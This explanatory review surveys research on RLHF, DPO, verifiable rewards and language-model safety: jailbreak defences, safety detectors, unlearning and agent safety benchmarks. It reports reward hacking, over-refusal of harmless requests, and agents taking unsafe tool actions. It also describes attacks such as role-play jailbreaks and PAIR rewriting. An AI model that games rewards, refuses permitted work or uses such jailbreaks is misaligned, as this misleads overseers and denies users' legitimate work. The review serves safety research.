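| Logic | 20% | 64% | 16% |
| Mathematics | 16% | 70% | 14% |
| All tasks | 30% | 55% | 15% |

RLHF clearly helped with writing but hardly at all with mathematics. The reward model was weak, picking the answer people preferred in only 65% of test pairs, where guessing would give 50%. On a separate benchmark scored by GPT-4, the language model's score rose from 6.37 to 6.75 out of 10. The human comparison is better evidence, because GPT-4 tends to give longer answers higher scores and the model's average answer grew from 306 to 380 tokens (words or parts of words).

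### Exact optimisation

Reinforcement learning takes a lot of compute and is often unstable. A popular alternative, direct preference optimization (DPO), skips it and trains the model directly on the preference pairs, raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. In *Towards Efficient Exact Optimization of Language Model Alignment*, Ji, Lu and colleagues (2024) argued that DPO optimizes a subtly different objective from RLHF. Haozhe Ji of CoAI led the work, and Wang was the fifth of eight authors.

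The RLHF objective has a known ideal solution:

π*(y) ∝ π₀(y) · e^(r(y)/β)

The ideal model π* starts from the old model's probability for each answer y and raises it according to the reward. If β is 1, one extra point of reward multiplies an answer's odds by about 2.7. A real language model can't match this ideal exactly, so how training measures the remaining distance matters. Ji and colleagues proved that RLHF minimises the "reverse" divergence KL(π ‖ π*), while a general form of DPO minimises the "forward" divergence KL(π* ‖ π).

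Suppose a concise answer and a detailed answer are both good, but a muddle of the two is bad. The ideal model almost never produces the muddle, and a real model can only be like A or B.

| | Concise | Muddled | Detailed | Forward divergence | Reverse divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal model | 49% | 2% | 49% | 0 | 0 |
| Model A | 30% | 40% | 30% | 0.42 | 0.90 |
| Model B | 90% | 9% | 1% | 1.58 | 0.64 |

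The forward measure favours A, even though 40% of A's answers are bad, because it heavily penalises B for almost never giving the detailed answer. The reverse measure favours B, which is less varied but usually good, because it penalises A for producing answers that the ideal model would avoid.

Their method, efficient exact optimization (EXO), minimises the reverse divergence without reinforcement learning. For each request, it samples several answers from the old model and calculates two sets of probabilities over them. The first comes from the reward scores, and the second from how much the new model has raised or lowered each answer's probability compared with the old model. Training brings the second set closer to the first. Ji and colleagues proved that, as the number of answers grows, EXO changes the model in the same direction as RLHF would. If there are human-labelled pairs but no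 reward model, EXO gives the preferred answer a target probability slightly below 1.

They tested EXO on summarizing Reddit posts and on helpful dialogue, using a model with 2.8 billion parameters. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred each method's output to the text people had chosen in the original dataset. PPO is the standard reinforcement-learning method for RLHF, and "best of 128" means generating 128 answers and keeping the one with the highest reward.

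| Method | Learns from | Summaries | Dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Preference pairs | 30.5% | 37% |
| EXO | Preference pairs | 55% | 51% |
| PPO | Reward model | 52% | 52% |
| DPO | Reward model | 41% | 49% |
| EXO | Reward model | 64% | 60% |
| Best of 128 | Reward model | 60% | 63% |

EXO beat DPO in every comparison and, when trained with a reward model, matched or beat PPO. Only the best-of-128 method, which takes much more computation, did better, and only on dialogue. In an instruction-following test with a 6-billion-parameter model, human judges preferred EXO to its closest rival by 5 percentage points. The theorems assume a very large number of sampled answers, but training on pairs uses just two, so the evidence for that version is mainly experimental. EXO is also vulnerable to a bad reward model, and Ji and colleagues still saw cases in which the model earned high scores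 without giving better answers. They had not tested EXO on models above 6 billion parameters.

### Diminishing returns

By late 2024, developers knew that language models improve predictably when their initial training uses more data and computing power. Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) tested in *Does RLHF Scale?* whether the same was true of RLHF. Wang was again a senior author, with Huang, Tang and Dong. The team trained more than 20 models with 9 billion to 200 billion parameters.

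Scaling up RLHF brought quickly diminishing returns. Before RLHF, the 9-billion-parameter model averaged 50.7 on five tests of mathematics, science, programming and general knowledge. RLHF with a reward model of the same size and four sampled answers per request raised the average to 52.3. Sampling 16 answers raised it only to 53.0, and also using a 32-billion-parameter reward model raised it to 53.6. Training on more requests helped at first, but test results then levelled off while the reward model kept scoring the answers higher.

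Larger language models also gained less. With the 32-billion-parameter reward model, the average gain on reasoning tests was 4.4% for the smallest language model and 1.9% for the largest. Hou and colleagues suspected that errors in the reward model were the cause, though larger models may also have had less room to improve on these tests. The reward model improved with more data, especially with a wider variety of questions.

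*Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that, with one training method, raising the share of newly collected data from 10% to 20% or 50% made the model worse. This suggested a shortage of good training requests.

### Rewards that a program can check

For mathematics and programming, developers can avoid the reward model's errors by having a program check the final answer. The language model receives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. This method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, became a standard way to train reasoning models in 2025. Two papers on making it more efficient list Wang as last author, usually the senior researcher's position.

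*Data-Efficient RLVR via Off-Policy Influence Guidance* (Zhu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) presents CROPI, a method for choosing which problems a model should practise on. CROPI calculates a gradient for each training problem, which is the direction in which practice on it would change the model. It also calculates the gradient for a small set of problems like those the model should learn to solve. If the two gradients point in similar directions, practice on the training problem should help.

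CROPI calculates these gradients from answers that the model wrote before training began. Having the current model attempt every problem would be slow, since writing answers took about nine times as long as the rest of a training step. CROPI also shrinks the gradients, which have billions of entries, by keeping a random tenth of the entries and compressing those. Oddly, this preserved the similarities between problems much better than compressing all the entries, perhaps because it discarded numerical noise.

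CROPI borrows a formula from information retrieval, Wang's original field, to choose problems that help with several benchmarks at once. It ranks every problem separately for each benchmark, then scores each problem by adding up 1/rank. A problem that comes first on one list and hundredth on another scores 1.01, while one that comes third on both scores 0.67, so the formula favours problems that are exceptionally useful for at least one benchmark. The model trains on the top 10%, and CROPI then ranks all the problems again for the improved model.

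In a test with 47,000 maths problems and a 1.5-billion-parameter model, CROPI needed 2.66 times fewer training steps than training on all of them. Including the time spent choosing problems, it was about 2.2 times as fast. Its final accuracy on the two target benchmarks was only slightly higher, at 70.3% against 69.4%. The researchers guided the selection with problems from those benchmarks' own test sets, which may have given CROPI an advantage there. But it also scored higher on four other benchmarks, at 29.6% against 27.1%.

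CROPI reuses the original model's answers, which give no gradient for a problem if they were all wrong. It therefore can't select that problem, even after the model has improved enough to learn from it. Zhu and colleagues tested CROPI only on single-question mathematics, with models of up to 7 billion parameters.

A model that never finds a correct answer also earns no reward to learn from. *Trust-Region Adaptive Policy Optimization* (Su, Guan and colleagues, 2025) addressed this by showing the model the beginning of an expert's solution and letting it finish. The method, TRAPO, trains the model to imitate the expert's part and uses reinforcement learning on the part the model writes itself. It adjusts how much of the solution to show based on how useful the help has been.

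Ordinary imitation minimises the forward divergence, which Ji and colleagues had criticised in DPO. TRAPO keeps this measure where the model is close to the expert but weakens imitation where they differ greatly, which moves training towards the reverse divergence. On five maths benchmarks, TRAPO did better than imitation alone, reinforcement learning alone, and the usual practice of doing one after the other.

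## Detecting, preventing and testing for unsafe behaviour in language models, 2023–2026

Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, but a jailbreak can often get round that training, for example by presenting the request as part of a role-play. Researchers measure the attack success rate, the share of jailbreak attempts that produce a harmful answer. A model could achieve a rate of zero by refusing every request, so researchers also measure over-refusal, which is refusing a harmless request because it looks harmful, such as a programmer's question about how to "kill" a process.

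Wang has worked on these problems with CoAI since 2023. His earlier bandit research dealt with attackers who falsify the rewards a system learns from, whereas a jailbreaker usually controls only the prompt. Zhexin Zhang is the first author of all six main papers, sharing equal credit with at least one colleague. Huang is the last author and Wang is second to last. The author lists do not show what Wang contributed.

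The publication list from Tsinghua University also includes several papers on jailbreak attacks, which help show where defences fail. An AAAI 2026 paper examines how emojis trigger toxic answers.

### A detector that follows the user's rules

A company that runs a chatbot needs to spot harmful answers automatically, but people disagree about what counts as harmful. If a user expresses a prejudice and the chatbot changes the subject, one company may accept that, while another may want the chatbot to challenge the remark. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2024) designed *ShieldLM*, a language model that checks an answer against whatever rules the company supplies and explains its verdict.

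Annotators labelled 14,387 pairs of requests and answers, in Chinese and English, as safe, unsafe or controversial. For each controversial answer, they wrote a loose rule that would make it safe and a strict rule that would make it unsafe. GPT-4 then wrote an explanation to fit each human label. The researchers fine-tuned an existing 14-billion-parameter model on 13,252 of the pairs, teaching it to call a controversial answer safe under the loose rule and unsafe under the strict one. They added irrelevant rules to about half of the examples, so the model had to work out which rule applied.

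The table shows how often each detector agreed with the human labels. Llama Guard 2 is a safety detector from Meta.

| Test set | ShieldLM | GPT-4 | Llama Guard 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The group's own | 89.3% | 79.2% | 68.6% |
| Red Team | 85.0% | 82.7% | 72.5% |
| Implicit Toxicity | 80.4% | 73.8% | 51.3% |
| DiaSafety | 71.6% | 67.8% | 61.5% |

ShieldLM's lead over GPT-4 was largest on the group's own test set, which came from the same collection as the training data. ShieldLM followed strict rules in 93.4% of cases, compared with 50.0% for GPT-4, but the two were nearly equal on loose rules.

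The share of answers judged safe depends a good deal on the rules used. When the researchers put 420 hostile prompts to a chatbot, people judged 90.2% of its answers safe under loose rules and 74.3% under strict ones. ShieldLM rated 88.8% and 78.1% safe, closer to the human figures than GPT-4's 97.6% and 86.4%.

Zhang and colleagues checked 200 of the explanations and found most reasonable. However, ShieldLM writes its verdict before the explanation, so the explanation cannot have shaped the verdict and may not give the real reason for it. Putting the explanation first lowered accuracy on the group's test set from 89.3% to 85.8%. Training without explanations lowered it to 85.6%, so the explanations helped in training whether or not they gave the real reasons for the verdicts.

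The researchers warned that ShieldLM may misjudge answers that require expert knowledge of law or biology, and that it does not cover risks such as manipulation. In two of its 2025 studies, the group graded answers with Llama Guard 3, a newer detector from Meta.

### Putting safety before helpfulness

A detector catches a harmful answer after the model has written it. In *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreaking Attacks Through Goal Prioritization*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) tried to prevent such answers. They argued that training teaches a model to be helpful and safe, but not which goal comes first when the two conflict. The model refuses a plainly harmful question because its training included similar ones, but a jailbreak looks unfamiliar, and the model may follow it like any other instruction.

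The simpler version of their defence needs no training. It uses a prompt that instructs the model to put safety before helpfulness and gives two examples: a harmless request it should answer and a harmful one it should refuse. Before responding, the model writes a short analysis of whether answering would break the rule. The developer can hide this analysis from the user.

The researchers combined 50 jailbreak prompts with 20 harmful questions to make 1,000 attempts. They compared their prompt with Self-Reminder, an earlier defence that tells the model not to produce harmful content but does not rank the two goals. The table shows attack success rates. Vicuna is a family of open models.

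| Model | No defence | Self-Reminder | Safety before helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 66.4% | 28.1% | 3.6% |
| GPT-4 | 48.3% | 7.2% | 3.1% |
| Vicuna, 33 billion parameters | 68.2% | 56.3% | 19.2% |
| Vicuna, 7 billion parameters | 57.8% | 43.7% | 35.0% |

The new prompt also included examples and an analysis step, which gave it an advantage over Self-Reminder. But when either was removed, ChatGPT's rate rose only to about 11%, still well below 28.1%, which supports the idea that ranking the goals matters. Stronger models benefited more, probably because they follow instructions better. They also lost less quality on ordinary requests. On one test, the share of answers that GPT-4 preferred to an older model's fell from 96% to 88% for ChatGPT and from 73% to 50% for the smallest Vicuna.

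The second version trains the model to follow the stated priority. If every training example included the instruction to put safety first, the model could learn to refuse harmful requests without paying attention to the instruction. The researchers therefore trained it on each harmful request twice, pairing the safety-first instruction with a refusal and a helpfulness-first instruction with a harmful answer. When the model is in use, the developer adds only the safety-first instruction.

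For the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, the attack success rate was 71.0% without safety training, 20.3% after ordinary refusal training, and 6.6% with the new method. When the training data contained no jailbreaks, the rate was 56.8% after ordinary refusal training and 34.0% with the new method.

The analysis step contributed more than the contrast between the two instructions. Leaving out the analysis raised the 6.6% to 14.4%, while leaving out the harmful answers raised it only to 8.0%. Because the harmful answers also train the model to give such answers on command, a developer who releases a model's weights might reasonably leave them out.

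### Unlearning harmful answers

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024) trained models to stop producing harmful answers, because these remain similar however people disguise the question. They first called their paper "Safe Unlearning", after the method, and later retitled it *From Theft to Bomb-Making*, after its main finding.

Each harmful question in the training data comes with a harmful answer h and a refusal s. The data also include ordinary requests with good answers g. Training minimises the average of

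−α log σ(−β log(P(h)/P₀(h))) − γ log P(s) − log P(g)

P is the probability that the model being trained assigns to an answer, P₀ is the original model's probability, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z). The first term makes harmful answers less likely, the second makes refusals more likely, and the third preserves the model's general ability. The constants α and γ set the weights of the first two terms, and β controls how quickly the first term fades.

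The fading keeps the unlearning from going too far. If β is 1, the first term (before weighting by α) starts at 0.69. It falls to 0.10 when the harmful answer is a tenth as likely as before, and to 0.01 when the answer is a hundredth as likely. Lowering the probability further barely reduces the term. The researchers took this term from an earlier method, negative preference optimization, and said that their additions were not the paper's main contribution.

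They trained the models on just 100 harmful questions and 1,000 ordinary conversations, with no jailbreak prompts, then attacked them with 100 different harmful questions. The table gives the attack success rates for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, and its over-refusal on 250 harmless requests. In the PAIR attack, a second language model keeps rewriting the request until it works. Circuit Breaker, another group's method, disrupts the model's internal representation of harmful answers.

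| Training | Hand-written jailbreaks | AutoDAN attack | PAIR attack | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety training added | 67.8% | 91% | 80% | 4.0% |
| Refusals only | 54.3% | 78% | 69% | 4.4% |
| Circuit Breaker | 3.9% | 4% | 7% | 5.2% |
| Safe Unlearning | 0.8% | 1% | 15% | 29.6% |

The first row somewhat exaggerates the danger, because the researchers had fine-tuned that model on ordinary conversations, which can weaken its safeguards. Even so, the gap between training on refusals and unlearning is very large. Safe Unlearning's weakness was that it refused too many harmless requests. On Llama, it refused nearly six times as many as Circuit Breaker. On Mistral, the other model the researchers tested, it refused fewer, at 7.2% against Circuit Breaker's 10.0%.

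Zhang and colleagues called the spread to unseen questions a "ripple effect" and offered two explanations. First, a model's internal representations of harmful answers are similar even when the questions are very different, so lowering the probability of some answers also lowers that of the others. Jailbroken questions look quite different from plain ones, which is why training on refusals does not carry over. Second, harmful answers share steps and phrases. For example, plans for many crimes include a false identity. After training, the model was extremely unlikely to begin a harmful plan with "Here", but the probability that it would begin an answer about business etiquette in Japan that way hardly changed, at 0.93.

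The term "unlearning" may be too strong, because the evidence shows that the trained models had become very unlikely to write harmful answers, but not that they had lost the underlying knowledge. They still gave useful answers to at least 97% of 100 harmless questions on related subjects. The method worked less well where the harm does not depend on specific knowledge, as with propaganda, subtle bias and requests that are harmful only in some contexts.

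### How the defences compare

Other researchers have since found support for the general approach. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) reported in *SafeLLM* that their own unlearning method resisted jailbreaks better than supervised fine-tuning or direct preference optimization. Safe Unlearning itself held up fairly well in tests reported in *JPU* (2026), a paper on a newer unlearning defence. Attack success rates against Safe Unlearning ranged from under 1% to about 16%, though the newer method did better in nearly every test.

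The group used AISafetyLab, a free toolkit of 13 attacks, 16 defences and seven ways of grading answers, to make its own comparison. Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025) described the toolkit in *AISafetyLab* and tested every attack against every defence on a weakly protected Vicuna model, using 50 harmful instructions. The table shows some of the results.

| Defence | Average attack success rate | Over-refusal |
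|---|---|---|
| None | 61.2% | 5.2% |
| Supervised safety training | 56.8% | 6.4% |
| Safe RLHF | 44.6% | 7.8% |
| Safe Unlearning | 14.8% | 20.0% |
| Robust Aligned | 11.8% | 93.2% |
| Goal prioritization (by prompt) | 10.2% | 17.6% |
| Prompt Guard | 0.0% | 5.2% |

Both of the group's methods did well on average, but they more than tripled over-refusal, and the AutoDAN attack still succeeded 74% of the time against goal prioritization. Prompt Guard, a small Meta model that screens incoming prompts, blocked every attack without increasing over-refusal. On this evidence, a developer would do better to start with a filter than with either of the group's methods.

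Some answers counted as successful attacks were not actually harmful. One attack had a 40% success rate against Safe Unlearning, but the answers were often fictional stories or repetitions of the question. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the field needed more reliable grading.

### Safety training for reasoning models

Reasoning models write out a long chain of thought before answering, which creates new ways for safety training to fail. Zhang, Loye and colleagues (2025) investigated this in *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models*. They first fine-tuned four models, with 7 billion to 32 billion parameters, on 1,000 safe responses from the larger reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, but this improved safety surprisingly little.

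The main cause was a pattern they called "weak vacillation", in which the reasoning rejects the harmful request but hesitates over harmless-looking details, such as whether to play the character a jailbreak asks for. A safety filter let these examples through because nothing in them was harmful. In a test on the smallest model, removing other kinds of bad reasoning made no difference, but removing weak vacillation as well cut the attack success rate from 45% to 21%.

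Only 6.6% of the responses were free of every bad pattern, so filtering would have discarded most of them. Instead, the researchers told DeepSeek-R1 to refuse harmful requests immediately, without considering other ways to comply, and collected new responses. They also tried short reasoning written by GPT-4o, a fixed checklist of eight kinds of harm, and refusals with no reasoning. The table averages the results for the four models. The reasoning score combines two mathematics tests and one programming test.

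| Safety training data | PAIR attack success | Over-refusal | Reasoning score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.0% | 2.0% | 64.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1's ordinary safe responses | 63.0% | 1.9% | 64.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1's immediate refusals | 13.0% | 7.5% | 62.7 |
| Short reasoning | 13.5% | 6.9% | 63.7 |
| Checklist | 7.0% | 9.4% | 64.1 |
| No reasoning | 38.5% | 4.8% | 56.0 |

Some reasoning clearly helped, as it had with goal prioritization, but it did not need to be long. The safety test had only 50 questions, so the small differences between the three best methods mean little. Reasoning performance fell modestly on average, but the drop was uneven. With immediate refusals, the 8-billion-parameter model's score fell from 47.2 to 41.9. The training mix also included 100 harmless requests. Without them, over-refusal on the smallest model was as high as 54.7%.

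Zhang and colleagues tested only supervised fine-tuning and left reinforcement learning to future work. Reinforcement learning may do better, because the model learns from its own answers instead of copying another's. In the AISafetyLab comparison, Safe RLHF beat supervised training. But that comparison used one weak model without long reasoning, and both methods left it easy to attack.

### Agents that act through tools

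An agent is a language model that can use tools, for example to send emails or change files, so it can do harm without writing anything objectionable. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2024) built *Agent-SafetyBench* to test how safely agents behave. It has 2,000 test cases in 349 simulated environments, with 250 cases for each of eight risks: leaking data, causing property loss, producing misinformation, spreading misinformation, causing physical harm, breaking the law or ethical standards, disrupting services, and writing dangerous code.

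In one test case, a user asks for the current infection rate. One tool returns a figure of 50%, and another can check whether a claim is correct. An agent that passes on the figure without checking it fails, even though the user meant no harm.

The researchers tested 16 agents built on models from 2024, and each behaved safely in less than 60% of cases. The table shows the share of safe results for some of them.

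| Agent | All cases | Cases with tools | Cases without tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 59.8% | 53.2% | 84.9% |
| GPT-4o | 44.2% | 36.9% | 72.5% |
| Llama 3.1 (405 billion parameters) | 35.4% | 24.0% | 79.6% |
| Qwen2.5 (7 billion parameters) | 18.8% | 13.5% | 38.9% |
| Average of all 16 | 38.5% | 30.4% | 68.4% |

Agents did much worse when they had tools, although most of those cases contained no jailbreak. They were weakest at avoiding tools with known problems, behaving safely only 12.5% of the time. They also often guessed when a request left out necessary information.

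Zhang and colleagues identified two underlying defects. Agents lacked robustness, often using tools incorrectly, and they lacked awareness of risk, so they might correctly carry out an instruction to switch off every fire alarm. The safer agents were about as helpful as the others on tasks they could complete safely, so they did not succeed merely by refusing.

Warning the agents about ten common mistakes helped the stronger ones a little, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet stayed below 70%. A fine-tuned model graded all the results. Its grades matched human labels on 91.5% of the 200 records checked, so small differences between agents are not reliable.

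The benchmark has become a standard reference. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) lists it as having the most test cases of the safety benchmarks covered. The main criticism is that its environments are unrealistic, since they are simulations written in Python and some, such as a mind-cloning service, have no real counterpart. *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) instead tests agents in 580 scenarios on software frameworks that companies use. *OpenAgentSafety* (2025) gives agents real tools inside an isolated computer environment, and has tested newer models including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.

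Xiong, Hao and colleagues (2026) used Agent-SafetyBench in *JANUS* to test guard models, which watch an agent and stop it before it does something unsafe. Without a guard, the attack success rate was 29.3%. That suggests some progress since 2024, but the set-up differed, so the scores are not directly comparable. A defence that only adds instructions to the prompt lowered the rate to 25.5%, in line with the Tsinghua group's finding that warnings do little. Meta's Llama Guard 3 lowered it to 12.7%, and the researchers' own guard, which predicts where a series of actions is heading, lowered it to 6.8%.

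They trained that guard with reinforcement learning. Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026) also used reinforcement learning to train a guard in *StepSafe*. They argued that a guard cannot learn when to step in from labels that mark a whole task as safe or unsafe, so their method rewards each decision separately. The guard should let the agent continue while there is no sign of risk, ask the user when a question could still prevent harm, and stop the agent before the harm becomes irreversible.
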